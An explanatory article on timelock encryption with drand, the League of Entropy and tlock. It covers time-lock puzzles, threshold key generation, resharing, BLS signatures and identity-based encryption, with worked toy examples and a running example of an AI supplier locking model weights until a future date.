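# drand, the League of Entropy and tlock: encrypting a file until a future date

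## Locking a file until a date: the problem and the parts of the solution

Timelock encryption scrambles a file so that nobody can read it before a chosen time and anyone with a copy can read it afterwards. tlock is a free, open-source program that does this, and Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler (2023) describe its design in their paper *tlock*. tlock depends on a public network of servers. The League of Entropy, a voluntary group of organisations, runs this network with software called drand.

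Suppose a company supplies an AI model to partners in other countries. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines. A supplier that wants to stay in control therefore keeps the weights and sells access over the internet. A partner that has built a hospital's booking system around the model could then lose access in an afternoon if the supplier goes bankrupt or its government orders it to cut off access. To reassure the partner, the supplier offers to hand over an encrypted copy of the weights today that can be decrypted from 1 January 2036, whether or not the supplier still agrees by then.

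A timelock reassures the partner because the supplier cannot cancel the date. Under a contract promising the weights in 2036, the supplier would keep them until then, and the partner would have to rely on the supplier's successors and the courts of its country. With a timelock, the partner already has the encrypted file, and the supplier gives away nothing usable before the date.

The idea predates the AI industry's interest in it. May (1993), in *Timed-Release Crypto*, a post to the Cypherpunks mailing list, imagined a software publisher who locks up source code and agrees to release it in ten years. May noted that the publisher might lie about what was in the package. The problem remains, because a partner who receives a locked file cannot tell whether it contains the promised weights or junk. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, acknowledged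 that their own scheme had the same problem. They added that a sender could in principle prove some properties of the hidden message, but that this would be difficult.

Rivest and colleagues wanted a message that nobody, including the sender, could decrypt until a set time had passed. In *Time-Lapse Cryptography*, Rabin and Thorpe (2006) put equal weight on the message being revealed at that exact moment, even if the sender has come to regret sending it. The supplier in the example cares mostly that the file stays locked until the date, and the partner cares mostly that it opens then, so a scheme has to guarantee both. Rivest and colleagues saw two ways to build one. The sender can hide the key in a calculation that takes a known time, or rely on agents who promise to keep something secret until the date.

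### Puzzles that take years to compute

Ordinary encryption uses a key, which is a long random number, to make a file unreadable, and the same key makes it readable again. With a time-lock puzzle, anyone can have the encrypted file, but recovering the key requires a long sequence of calculations.

The maker of the puzzle multiplies two large secret prime numbers, p and q, to get a number n. She picks a starting number a, squares it and keeps the remainder after division by n, then does the same to each new remainder, for t squarings in total. The result, a^(2^t) modulo n, masks the key. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers working in parallel finish no sooner than one. Because the maker knows the primes, she can first reduce the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1) to a manageable size and get the same result almost at once. She then publishes n, a, t and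 the masked key, and erases the primes.

Choosing t is the hard part. In 1999 MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science marked its 35th anniversary by sealing a time capsule, to be opened when someone solved a puzzle that Ronald Rivest had designed to last another 35 years. In his 2019 talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest explained how he had set the puzzle's difficulty. He estimated that a 1999 computer could do 3,000 squarings a second, and he used the chip industry's forecasts to assume that computers would become 13 times faster by 2012 and a further 5 times faster after that. This gave about 80 trillion squarings, which would have taken a 1999 computer roughly 850 years.

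Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, finished on 15 April 2019. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) gives his computing time as three years and three months, while MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019) gives three and a half years. By Rivest's figure, Fabrot averaged about 780,000 squarings a second, roughly four times the speed the forecast implied for the end of the 35 years. A separate team finished on 10 May after two months of computing on chips it had configured for this one task.

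The puzzle lasted twenty years from 1999, partly because Fabrot started late; the computing took less time. Rivest joked that his estimate was within a factor of two, which is fair if one counts all twenty years. He has since issued a new puzzle, which MIT CSAIL expects to take until at least 2034.

A supplier who locked weights with a puzzle would have to guess how fast chips will be in a decade, and the partner with the best hardware would unlock them first. Somebody also has to keep a machine working on the puzzle the whole time, and a partner who starts five years late finishes about five years late, less any time saved by faster machines. Rivest and colleagues thought the method best for periods under a month. Its one advantage over the alternative is that it involves no third party who could leak the key or go out of business.

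### Agents who keep a secret until the date

May's own 1993 proposal relied on people. In his example, a message was to be read after 30 years, and the encrypted text and the pieces of its key would circulate the whole time. Independent escrow agents would each be paid to hold a piece of the key without knowing what it opened. Rating agencies would mix test messages with the real ones to catch agents who peeked. Because some agents would surely disappear in 30 years, May suggested splitting the key into eight pieces, any five of which would be enough to recover it.

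Splitting a key in this way goes by the name of secret sharing, each piece is a share, and the number of shares that suffices is the threshold. The standard method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, needs only school geometry. Say the secret is 7 and any two holders should be able to recover it. Draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at height 7, such as 7 + 3x, and tell the holders its height at x = 1, 2, 3 and so on: 10, 13, 16. Two points fix a line, so any two holders can draw it and read off the 7. One holder alone can draw a line from a single point to any height on the axis, and learns nothing. For a threshold of five, a curve that takes five points to fix replaces the line. (Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders, as in the puzzle, so that a share gives no hint of the secret's size.)

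In *Re: Timed-release crypto and information economics*, May (1995) called his scheme "more conceptual than practical". A week later Amir Herzberg raised a problem with it, in a message that May quoted to the list. If agents hold the same shares for decades, a thief has decades to break into one agent after another until he has enough shares. Herzberg proposed refreshing the shares periodically. The drand software has a procedure of this kind, called resharing.

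Another, more mundane problem was that May's agents had to store something for every customer. Rivest and colleagues removed that requirement. In one version of their scheme, the agents use public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message with a public key but only the matching private key opens it. Each agent makes one key pair for each future day, publishes all the public keys immediately, and publishes each private key when its day arrives. A sender splits the file's key into shares and locks each share with a different agent's public key for the chosen day, without needing to contact the agents.

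The drawback is a long list of keys. Rivest and colleagues estimated that one key a day for fifty years would take up a modest 3.6 megabytes or so. For a key every three seconds, the interval that tlock now offers, the same calculation gives more than 100 gigabytes.

*Scalable, Server-Passive, User-Anonymous Timed Release Public Key Encryption from Bilinear Pairing* (Blake and Chan, 2004) describes a scheme that does not need the list. The sender combines one permanent public key with the release time. The server only publishes one short value at each release time, and every recipient uses the same value. The server never communicates with senders or recipients and holds no information about them. Hewlett-Packard had built a "Time Vault Service" on a related idea two years earlier, according to slides that Gailly and colleagues showed at a conference in 2023. But a single trusted server can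 open every file early, and if it fails, the files stay locked.

Rabin and Thorpe returned to using a group, a network of parties that jointly creates a key pair for each release time. Nobody knows the private key until the parties put it together and publish it. Rabin and Thorpe intended the service to be a public utility that issues a continuous stream of keys. They remarked that after more than a decade no solution was in common use. As far as Gailly and colleagues know, nobody ever deployed Rabin and Thorpe's design either.

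By 2006 most of the cryptography was available, but there was no group of organisations willing to run servers for years so that people could lock files. tlock solved this problem by using a network that already existed for another reason.

### drand, the League of Entropy and tlock

That other reason was public randomness. A randomness beacon publishes a new, checkable random value at fixed intervals, for use in lotteries, random samples and other draws that nobody should be able to predict or rig. Filecoin, a data-storage network, uses drand's values to choose which participant acts next. If a single company ran a beacon, the public would have to trust it not to look at future values early. In 2019 the internet company Cloudflare announced the League of Entropy as a shared alternative. It was to publish a new value every sixty seconds, with enough servers to keep the beacon running if a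 few went offline.

The beacon's values come from digital signatures. Signatures reverse the roles that the two keys have in encryption. The holder of the private key computes a number from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that only this private key could have produced it. In drand, the message is the number of a time slot, called a round. Anyone can work out years ahead which round will fall on 1 January 2036, but the signature on that round's number should stay unknown until that day.

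drand is the software that a group of servers uses to produce these signatures together. The League of Entropy is the group of organisations, or operators, that run it. There were 15 of them in July 2026, according to drand's website. Each server, or node, holds one share of a master key that no node has in full, and a threshold number of nodes must cooperate to sign a round. tlock is an encryption scheme that runs entirely on the computers of the people who lock and open files. It relies on a mathematical coincidence between signatures and encryption that lets the signature on a round also serve as the key to every file locked to that round. The operators never see the files and don't need to know they exist, since they sign the same round numbers whether or not any files are locked to them. The size of a file matters little, because tlock encrypts the file itself in the ordinary way and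 time-locks only the short key to it.

The supplier and the partner therefore don't have to ask the League for anything, and the League has made no agreement with either of them.

### Early opening and non-release

A timelock that relies on agents can fail in two ways. In early opening, someone can decrypt the file before the chosen round. In non-release, the signature for that round never appears and the file stays locked. Rivest and colleagues considered both in 1996, when they wrote about agents who might sell their future secrets and about the "death or disappearance" of agents.

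The threshold determines both how many dishonest agents it takes to open the file early and how many agents can be lost before nobody can open it. With May's threshold of five out of eight, five dishonest agents can open the file early, and losing four agents makes it impossible to open. Raising the threshold to seven means that seven agents must conspire to open it early, but losing any two then makes the file permanently impossible to open.

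The failures also harm different people. Early opening harms the supplier, who cannot take back the released weights. It can go unnoticed, because a group of operators that signs a future round in private need not publish the result. Non-release harms the partner, and everyone will notice it on the release date. A supplier who still has the weights could fix it by handing over a new copy, but the partner would then depend again on the supplier's goodwill, which the timelock was supposed to replace.

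drand's *Timelock Encryption*, a page of the project's documentation, acknowledges both dangers. If enough malicious nodes to reach the threshold joined the network, they could generate all its future values. If the League shut down, its members would delete their keys. The second warning has a precedent on a small scale: when the League retired fastnet, an earlier network for timelock encryption, drand's *fastnet to be sunset* (2023) told users that the operators would delete their shares and that anyone with a file locked beyond December 2023 should lock it again on the new network.

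## How the drand network signs each round

Whether a file can be opened early, and whether the signature needed to open it is released, depend on who holds shares of the master key. The nodes in a drand network create these shares through distributed key generation when the network starts. They use the shares to sign each round, and occasionally replace them without changing the master key.

As a small example, suppose three nodes run a network with a threshold of two. They calculate modulo 13, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 13, so 9 + 7 gives 3 and −7 is the same as 6. Since 2 × 7 = 14 gives 1, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 7. A real drand network uses an enormous prime number instead of 13, and each share is 32 bytes.

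### Creating a master key that nobody knows

Shamir's secret sharing needs a dealer who knows the secret and hands out the shares. Such a dealer could sign any future round alone, so the network would be no safer than a single trusted server. *SoK* (Raikwar and Gligoroski, 2022), a survey of randomness beacons, traces drand's design to an earlier scheme by Cachin and colleagues that had a trusted dealer. drand removes the dealer by having every node give the other nodes shares of its own secret.

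In the example, node 1 picks the secret 1 and the line 1 + 2x. Node 2 picks 7 + 5x and node 3 picks 10 + 10x. Each node calculates the value of its line at x = 1, 2 and 3, keeps the value for its own number and sends the other two to the matching nodes.

| | for node 1 | for node 2 | for node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 deals from 1 + 2x | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Node 2 deals from 7 + 5x | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| Node 3 deals from 10 + 10x | 7 | 4 | 1 |
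| Final share (sum modulo 13) | 9 | 0 | 4 |

Each node adds up its column to get its share. The shares 9, 0 and 4 lie on the line f(x) = 5 + 4x, which is the sum of the three lines, and the master key is f(0) = 5. No node has seen this key; node 1, for example, knows only its own line and one point on each of the others, which is equally consistent with every possible master key. The League created its key this way, so the key was never in the memory of any single device, as Gailly and colleagues point out.

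A dishonest node could still send out numbers that don't lie on one line. To rule this out, each node also publishes its line in disguised form, using an elliptic curve. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding seven copies of a point G gives 7·G. A computer can do this quickly even for a multiplier hundreds of digits long, but nobody knows a practical way for today's computers to recover the multiplier from the result. In the example, adding 13 copies of a point gives zero, so the multipliers also follow the rules of arithmetic modulo 13.

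So node 1 keeps the numbers 1 and 2 secret and publishes the points 1·G and 2·G. Node 3, which received a 7 from node 1, checks that 7·G equals 1·G + 3·(2·G). Anyone can also compute the network's public key by adding the published points that stand for the three secrets. The sum 1·G + 7·G + 10·G is 18·G, which equals 5·G. This point corresponds to the master key, 5, without revealing it.

drand's *Concepts*, the specification of the protocol, divides the procedure into phases. The nodes first send each other their shares, encrypted so that only the recipient can read them, along with the disguised lines (with a threshold above two, these are curves). Each node then reports which shares arrived and passed the check. If a node complains about a share, the node that dealt it has to publish that share unencrypted for everyone to check. The others exclude a dealer who fails this test and add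 up what remains. A phase ends when all the messages are in or when time runs out, after 30 seconds in drand's example. A node that is offline or misbehaves can end up without a valid share, so the committee may be smaller than the list of nodes that began.

### Signing with shares

The nodes sign each round without ever combining their shares. They first use a hash function to turn the round's number into a point on the curve, H(round). A hash function converts any input into an output that looks random but is always the same for the same input. Someone who had the master key s would sign by multiplying H(round) by s. Signatures of the form s·H(round) are called BLS signatures, after the cryptographers Boneh, Lynn and Shacham. Since nobody has s, each node i instead multiplies the point by its own share s_i and broadcasts the result, s_i·H(round), as its partial signature.

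Suppose node 2 is offline. Nodes 1 and 3 broadcast 9·H and 4·H, where H is short for H(round). Whoever receives both can combine them by Lagrange interpolation, which is a recipe for finding the height of a line or curve at zero from enough points on it. For a line with known heights at x = 1 and x = 3, the height at zero is 3/2 times the first minus 1/2 times the second. Modulo 13, 3/2 is 3 × 7 = 21, or 8, and −1/2 is −7, or 6. Applied to the shares themselves, these coefficients would give back the master key:

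8 × 9 + 6 × 4 = 96 = 5 (modulo 13)

Applied to the partial signatures, they give the master key's signature:

8·(9·H) + 6·(4·H) = 96·H = 5·H

Nobody had to compute the 5 to get this result. For a higher threshold t, any t nodes are enough, and the coefficient for node i is the product of j/(j − i) over the other participating nodes j.

If node 3 had been offline instead of node 2, the coefficients for nodes 1 and 2 would have been 2 and 12. Then 2 × 9 + 12 × 0 = 18, which is again 5, and the signature is again 5·H. drand's *Cryptography* explains that the result doesn't depend on which t nodes took part, and that each message and key have only one valid signature. Some other widely used schemes mix a fresh random number into every signature, so signing the same message twice gives two different results. Timelock encryption needs a unique signature because nobody who locks a file today can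 know which nodes will be running in 2036.

To check a signature, one needs an operation called a pairing. drand's curve comes with two separate groups of points, and a pairing e takes one point from each and produces a value with the property that e(a·P, b·Q) = e(P, Q)^(ab). It therefore makes no difference which of the two points carries a multiplier. On the network that tlock uses, H(round) and the signatures are in one group, and G and the public key are in the other. Given a claimed signature σ and the public key 5·G, anyone can test whether

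e(H, 5·G) = e(σ, G)

If σ is 5·H, both sides equal e(H, G)^5. The test uses only public information, so a user can download a round signature from any server, even an untrusted one, and check it.

The nodes check partial signatures in the same way. Adding all the disguised lines gives 5·G and 4·G, the disguised form of 5 + 4x. Its height at x = 3 is 5·G + 3·(4·G) = 17·G, or 4·G, which serves as node 3's own public key. A dishonest node can refuse to sign, but if it sends a false partial signature, the others notice and ignore it.

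Users who only want a random number apply a hash function to the finished signature. For timelock encryption, the signature itself is what matters.

### Replacing the shares

A network meant to last for decades must let operators join and leave. It must also guard against the attacker in Herzberg's objection, who steals shares gradually. Running key generation again would solve both problems, but it would produce a new master key, and the new committee could not open files that people had already locked. Resharing keeps the master key and puts the shares on a new line.

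The nodes of the old committee again act as dealers, except that each now starts its line at its existing share instead of a random secret. A threshold of them is enough. Say node 1, with the share 9, picks 9 + x, and node 3, with the share 4, picks 4 + 7x. The three members of the new committee receive 10, 11 and 12 from node 1, and 11, 5 and 12 from node 3. Each combines its two numbers with the familiar coefficients 8 and 6:

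- new node 1: 8 × 10 + 6 × 11 = 146 = 3
- new node 2: 8 × 11 + 6 × 5 = 118 = 1
- new node 3: 8 × 12 + 6 × 12 = 168 = 12

The new shares 3, 1 and 12 lie on the line 5 + 11x, which has a different slope from the old line but also starts at 5. An old node can't use a different starting number, because the other nodes compare the start of its disguised line with its known public key, which for node 3 is 4·G.

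The new committee may have different members, a different size and a different threshold, but users don't notice the change. When drand (2023) announced timelock encryption on the League's main network, it told users that resharing never changes a network's public key.

New shares 1 and 3 give 8 × 3 + 6 × 12 = 96, which is 5 modulo 13, as before. Suppose a thief stole node 1's share, 9, before the resharing and node 3's share, 12, after it. He gets 8 × 9 + 6 × 12 = 144, which is 1 modulo 13 and useless to him. Herzberg had asked for this protection, and drand's *Security Model* recommends resharing often for this reason, even if the nodes stay the same.

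However, the old shares 9 and 4 still give 5. The new committee's software rejects partial signatures made with old shares, but two former holders who kept their shares can combine them without the committee. So resharing protects locked files only if enough of the old nodes delete their shares.

Raikwar and Gligoroski list the difficulty of changing members as a weakness of beacons that rely on distributed key generation. The number of messages grows with the square of the number of nodes, which would be a burden with thousands of nodes, but drand's developers consider the extra traffic unimportant for a couple of dozen.

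### Chained and unchained rounds

When the League began, its nodes signed a message for each round that combined the round number with the previous round's signature, so the signatures formed a chain. Chaining is harmless in a lottery but rules out timelock encryption, because a sender has to know, when encrypting, the message that the nodes will sign in the chosen round. On a chained network with a round every 30 seconds, nobody knows the message for the first round of 2036 until the previous round is signed, about 30 seconds earlier.

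drand's *multi frequency support and timelock encryption capabilities* (2022) introduced unchained rounds in February 2022. In unchained mode the message depends only on the round number, and anyone can compute H(round), though not the signature, for any future round immediately. The same update allowed one node to take part in several networks with different settings. The League could therefore add unchained networks for timelock encryption, first fastnet and then quicknet, and keep the chained one going on the same machines.

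In *quicknet is live on the League of Entropy mainnet*, Romailler argues that chaining rounds adds little protection against an attacker who controls a threshold of shares. On an unchained network, the attacker can sign a single round in 2036 directly, whereas on a chained network he must work through every round in between. But a threshold of shares is enough to compute the master key, which lets him run through the chain on his own computer much faster than the network does.

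A rough calculation supports his claim. Twenty years of 30-second rounds come to about 21 million signatures. Gailly and colleagues measured about 540 tlock encryptions a second on a desktop processor, and signing a round should take no longer than one encryption. At that speed, the chain would delay the attacker by about half a day.

### From a date to a round number

The League started quicknet on 23 August 2023. Its settings, as Romailler gives them, are as follows.

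| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Time between rounds | 3 seconds |
| Start of round 1 | Unix time 1692803367 (23 August 2023, 15:09:27 UTC) |
| Mode | unchained |
| Scheme name | bls-unchained-g1-rfc9380 |
| Size of a round signature | 48 bytes |
| Size of the public key | 96 bytes (in hexadecimal it begins 83cf0f28) |
| Chain hash | 52db9ba70e0cc0f6eaf7803dd07447a1f5477735fd3f661792ba94600c84e971 |
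| Threshold in October 2023 | 12 of 22 nodes |

The chain hash is a fingerprint of the network's permanent features, including its public key, start time and interval. It stays the same after a resharing, so software can use it to identify quicknet for as long as the network exists. The hash does not cover the threshold, which can change. The "rfc9380" in the scheme name refers to a published standard for turning a message into a point on the curve. The League started quicknet to correct a mistake in fastnet, which did not follow that standard.

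The League's chained network has 96-byte signatures and a 48-byte public key, the reverse of quicknet's sizes. drand swapped them because a network has one public key but keeps producing signatures. Quicknet produces one every three seconds, which adds up to about half a gigabyte a year, and would add up to twice that with the older sizes.

A sender can convert a date into a round number with one line of arithmetic. Computers commonly measure time as Unix time, the number of seconds since the beginning of 1970 in UTC. For quicknet:

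round = (time − 1692803367) / 3 + 1

The sender rounds the result of the division down, then adds 1 because round 1 begins at the start time.

Suppose the supplier wants to keep the weights locked until 1 January 2046, ten years longer than first planned. Midnight UTC on that day is Unix time 2398377600. Subtracting the start time leaves 705,574,233 seconds, and dividing by 3 gives exactly 235,191,411. Round 1 began at the start time, so the file has to be locked to round 235,191,412. The original date in 2036 corresponds to round 129,985,012. Both rounds begin exactly at midnight, because the start time is divisible by 3 and a quicknet round therefore begins at every full minute.

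The Bittensor blockchain uses quicknet to hide data temporarily. Its user guide *Timelock* explains that a one-hour delay lasts an hour by the clock, however fast or slowly the blockchain is running.

Only the nodes' software ties round numbers to dates, though. Mathematically, a threshold of nodes could sign round 235,191,412 today. Each node waits until its own clock reaches the round's scheduled time before releasing its partial signature. The drand project calls the network a reference clock, and a round signature attests only that the time has come according to the network. If too few nodes are running then, the signature is delayed until enough are back.

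### What has to hold for this to work

drand requires a threshold of more than half the nodes, and it assumes that fewer than half are malicious during key generation. With quicknet's 2023 figures the two rules fit together neatly. Ten malicious nodes out of 22 fall two short of the threshold, and the twelve honest ones are just enough to sign without them. An eleventh malicious node would still not let the attackers sign on their own, but by refusing to take part they could bring the network to a halt.

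Gailly and colleagues claim security for tlock under the same condition, against attackers who choose their victims before the protocol starts. Raikwar and Gligoroski likewise list drand as not secure against adaptive attackers, who pick their targets as they go along. The mathematical guarantee therefore doesn't cover the attacker a supplier has to worry about, since anyone who spent twenty years trying to break into the League would surely be adaptive. The lack of a proof does not show that such an attack would work, and in practice resharing makes it harder, because the attacker has to collect a full threshold of shares before the next resharing makes the stolen ones incompatible with the new ones.

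Key generation requires stricter timing than signing. The nodes' clocks must agree to within about a second, and messages must arrive within a known time, because a node that answers too late risks exclusion. For signing, the clocks need only be accurate on the scale of the interval between rounds, which drand puts at tens of seconds. The interval on quicknet is three seconds, but servers that synchronise their clocks over the internet normally stay within one second.

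The nodes must also briefly trust a coordinator. Before key generation, one node collects everybody's public keys, assembles the group list and sends it to the others. Participants need a common secret to get onto the list, but drand still assumes that the coordinator is fully honest at this stage, since a dishonest one might add its own machines to the list. Once the list is settled, the coordinator has no more power than any other node.

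drand admits that its software does not fully meet one of its own assumptions. All nodes should receive identical copies of every message during key generation, and nothing in the software strictly ensures this. A malicious node could send different disguised lines to different nodes and leave the committee split between two public keys. The damage would be obvious, since the nodes publish the public key they arrived at and a split committee may be unable to sign anything. The operators would then have to start again. For a new network this is a nuisance and little more.

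A subtler weakness is that a malicious participant can influence which master key the key generation produces, though without learning the key. Cloudflare's documentation says such a key is safe for threshold signing. The drand project is more cautious and says the existing proof does not strictly cover BLS signatures, though it believes the result carries over.

During resharing, at least the old threshold of old nodes and the new threshold of new nodes must be online and honest. On quicknet in October 2023, the old threshold was twelve nodes, the same number needed to sign a round. If fewer than twelve working shares had survived, the League could not have repaired the network by recruiting new operators, because the remaining nodes would not have had enough shares to pass on the master key.

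## How tlock encrypts to a future round

tlock can use round signatures as decryption keys because of identity-based encryption, which cryptographers first wanted for email.

### A name as a public key

With ordinary public-key encryption, Alice must find Bob's public key and check that it is his before she can encrypt a message to him. In 1984 Adi Shamir asked for a system in which any piece of text could be a public key, so that Alice could encrypt a message to "bob@company.com" without looking anything up. Boneh and Franklin presented what they considered the first usable system in 2001 and published the full version of their paper, *Identity-Based Encryption from the Weil Pairing*, in 2003.

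In their system, a central authority holds a master key s and publishes the matching public key s·G. When Bob wants to read his mail, he proves to the authority that the address is his. The authority hashes the address to a point on the curve, multiplies this point by s and gives Bob the result, s·H("bob@company.com"), as his private key. Bob can get this key after Alice has sent her message.

A BLS signature on a message is also the master key times the hash of the message. The authority's signature on "bob@company.com" and Bob's private key are therefore the same point. The drand committee signs round numbers, so a sender can encrypt to a round number as if it were a name, and the private key for that name is the round signature. Nobody has this key until the committee signs the round, when it becomes public.

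Boneh and Franklin came close to this. They suggested that Alice could add a date to Bob's address, so that Bob could read the message only once the authority issued his key for that day. They described this as a way to "send messages into the future". They also noted that several servers could share the master key so that it would never be in one place.

Gailly and colleagues credit the computer scientist Bryan Ford with the idea of combining identity-based encryption with threshold BLS signatures. Ford's *Threshold Logical Clocks for Asynchronous Distributed Coordination and Consensus* (2019) proposed time capsules that work this way, but for a network without a common clock. There, a sender seemingly has to predict how fast the network will run. Quicknet's rounds occur at set times, so its users don't need to make this prediction.

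### Locking and opening a message

Boneh and Franklin first gave a simple version of their scheme, which is the easiest way to see why it works. The sender picks a secret random number r and computes

e(H(round), s·G)^r

Everything here except r is public. The sender hashes the result to get a string of random-looking bits, which she uses as a mask. She combines the mask with the message using XOR, written ⊕, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Applying the same mask again recovers the message. The sender attaches the point U = r·G to the masked message and discards r.

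Once the committee has published the round signature s·H(round), a recipient computes its pairing with U. A pairing turns multipliers on either point into exponents, so the two calculations agree:

e(H(round), s·G)^r = e(H(round), G)^(rs) = e(s·H(round), r·G)

The sender computes the shared value using r, and the recipient computes it using the signature. Gailly and colleagues write this value as e(G1, H(round))^(rs), where G1 is their name for the base point G. Someone who tries to decrypt the file before the date has neither r nor the signature, and there is no known practical way for today's computers to find the value from the public points alone.

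The three-node network from the previous section, which uses arithmetic modulo 13 and has a master key of 5, can serve as a check. Suppose H(round) is 6·P, where P is the base point of the group that contains the signatures, and the sender picks r = 4.

- The sender computes e(6·P, 5·G)^4. The exponent of e(P, G) is 6 × 5 × 4 = 120, which is 3 modulo 13. She attaches U = 4·G.
- The committee's signature is 5·(6·P) = 30·P, or 4·P. The recipient computes e(4·P, 4·G), whose exponent is 4 × 4 = 16, which is also 3.

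Numbers this small give no security, since anyone could find r by comparing U with the thirteen multiples of G. The real curve has too many multiples to try, because r can be up to 77 digits long. The scheme also relies on the fact that nobody knows the multiplier that turns P into the real H(round). Someone who knew these multipliers could divide one out of an old signature to get s·P, then multiply s·P by the multiplier for any future round to get that round's signature.

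The simple version has a weakness. If someone flips a bit of the masked message, the same bit of the decrypted message flips too, and the recipient has no way to notice. tlock uses Boneh and Franklin's full version, which detects such changes. It needs three more hash functions. H2 and H4 produce strings as long as the message M, and H3 produces a number. The letter σ, which stood for a signature in the previous section, here means a random string. To lock M, the sender's computer does the following:

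1. Compute the round's public key, PK = e(H(round), s·G).
2. Choose a random string σ as long as M.
3. Compute r = H3(σ, M).
4. Compute U = r·G.
5. Compute V = σ ⊕ H2(PK^r).
6. Compute W = M ⊕ H4(σ).

The locked message consists of U, V and W. V is σ under a mask that only the round signature can remove, and W is M under a mask made from σ. The sender now derives r from σ and M instead of choosing it at will, because the recipient has to be able to recompute it. If r depended on M alone, an attacker could guess a message, compute its r and compare r·G with U. Including the random σ prevents this.

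To open the message, the recipient's computer takes the round signature, here called π, and reverses the steps:

1. Compute σ = V ⊕ H2(e(π, U)).
2. Compute M = W ⊕ H4(σ).
3. Compute r = H3(σ, M).
4. Accept M only if r·G equals U.

Suppose, in the toy network, that M is 1010 and σ is 1011, and that the hash functions give r = 4, H2 = 0110 and H4(σ) = 0011. Then V is 1101 and W is 1001. The recipient removes the H2 mask from V to get σ, computes H4(σ), and removes that mask from W to get 1010. If someone had changed W to 1000, the message would have come out as 1011. On a real curve, H3 would then almost certainly have given a different r, so r·G would not have matched U and the recipient's computer would have rejected the message. The same check fails for anyone who tries to open the message with a different round's signature.

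The sender's software must forget both r and σ, because either of them is enough to open the message early.

### From sixteen bytes to a file of any size

The masks have a fixed, short length, so tlock alone can lock only 16 bytes. For anything larger, it works with age, a free file encryption program. age generates a random 16-byte file key and uses it to encrypt the file with ChaCha20-Poly1305, a fast conventional cipher. tlock then locks the file key. This common practice of using a slow method for the key and a fast one for the data is called hybrid encryption.

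The locked file begins with a few lines of readable text containing the word "tlock", the round number, the chain hash that identifies the network, and then U, V and W. On quicknet, U is 96 bytes and V and W are 16 each, so the locked key is 128 bytes long. Anyone with the file can see from the header when it will open. Changing the round number to an earlier one does not help an attacker, because the earlier round's signature produces the wrong mask.

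Sixteen bytes allow about 3 × 10^38 possible file keys, far too many to try. The weak spot is the supplier's computer, which has the file key in memory while it encrypts. Anyone who copies the key then can open the file without waiting for the round signature.

A sender also needs the right public key. The tlock command-line program, tle, fetches network details from a server, and a dishonest server could supply its own public key and later open the file. In the program's instructions, Gailly and colleagues tell users to identify the network by its chain hash. This guards against a substituted key because the hash covers the public key.

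### Speed and the choice of groups

Gailly and colleagues measured two versions of tlock, one in the programming language Go and one in TypeScript, which runs in web browsers. They used an AMD Ryzen 9 5900X, a 12-core desktop processor.

| Operation | Go, per second | TypeScript, per second |
|---|---|---|
| One pairing | 1,133 | 73 |
| Locking a key | 539 | 26 |
| Opening a key | 1,014 | 56 |

The slowest of these, locking a key in TypeScript, takes 38 milliseconds. Unlike a time-lock puzzle, tlock needs no more arithmetic for a delay of twenty years than for one of twenty seconds. Someone who locks many files to one round can save time by computing the round's public key once.

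The measurements were made before the League shortened its signatures by swapping the groups used for its public keys and signatures. The swap helps people who check signatures on a blockchain, where every byte and calculation costs money. It is worse for tlock, which does many of its calculations in the public key's group, and it doubles the size of U. Gailly and colleagues expected the swap to affect tlock's performance but thought decryption would stay relatively fast. A supplier locking a single set of weights would hardly notice the difference.

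They also think the scheme could be made faster by dropping its protection against attackers who submit altered messages for decryption. They consider this protection unnecessary for a timelock that everyone can open, and they planned to implement the lighter variant.

### What the proofs cover

Cryptographers define security with a game. The attacker chooses a future round and two messages of equal length, receives one of them locked to that round, and has to say which it is. He may request the signatures of any number of other rounds, in any order, and have other locked messages opened for him. The scheme is secure if his chance of answering correctly is at most negligibly better than a coin toss. The millions of signatures quicknet publishes each year should therefore not help anyone open a file locked to a round it has not yet signed.

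Gailly and colleagues claim that tlock meets this definition if most nodes are honest, the attacker chooses in advance which nodes to corrupt, and three other assumptions hold.

The first assumption is that the hash functions behave like random oracles, meaning that their outputs are as unpredictable as if they had been chosen at random. No real hash function is random, and Boneh and Franklin point out that a proof in this idealised setting does not guarantee security in the real world. Cryptographers still use such proofs because they rule out many kinds of mistake.

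The other two assumptions are that two problems on the curve are hard. The gap Diffie-Hellman problem is to find ab·G from a·G and b·G, when checking a proposed answer is easy. Someone who could solve problems of this kind could forge a signature by finding s·H(round) from s·G and H(round). In the co-bilinear Diffie-Hellman problem, the attacker sees points produced by three secret multipliers, but not the multipliers themselves, and has to find the pairing value whose exponent is their product. For tlock, the multipliers would be s, r and the unknown number that takes the generator to H(round). A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems.

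Boneh and Franklin proved their scheme secure for a single authority. For the simple version, the proven guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of private keys the attacker has seen, and quicknet will have published more than 235 million by 2046. The weaker guarantee does not give anyone a way to attack the scheme.

tlock replaces the single authority with a committee. Gailly and colleagues show that decryption recovers the message and argue that tlock inherits its security from the two older schemes it combines. They promised a full proof in the final version of their paper, but none seems to have appeared. The public archive still lists the paper as a preprint and records no activity after February 2023. When Melissaris and Romailler looked back on the project in a January 2025 talk for the US standards agency NIST, they recommended the same preprint as further reading.

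The lack of a final paper leaves a smaller gap than it might seem, because both building blocks have their own proofs. Still, a supplier planning to rely on tlock for twenty years would have good reason to want the complete argument written down so that other cryptographers could check it for errors.

### The code review of 2023

In 2023 the drand team hired Kudelski Security, a Swiss security company, to look for programming mistakes, which can make even a sound scheme fail. Kudelski Security's *Audit of drand Timelock Encryption* (2023) covers the Go and TypeScript versions of tlock, a demonstration website called timevault, and parts of the software they depend on. The reviewers concentrated on the security of the protocol and on whether the code matched the paper. They found one high-severity problem, five medium and three low, and reported that the developers had corrected all nine by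 23 May 2023. According to drand's *Security Assessment of our tlock scheme*, none would have endangered files people had already encrypted.

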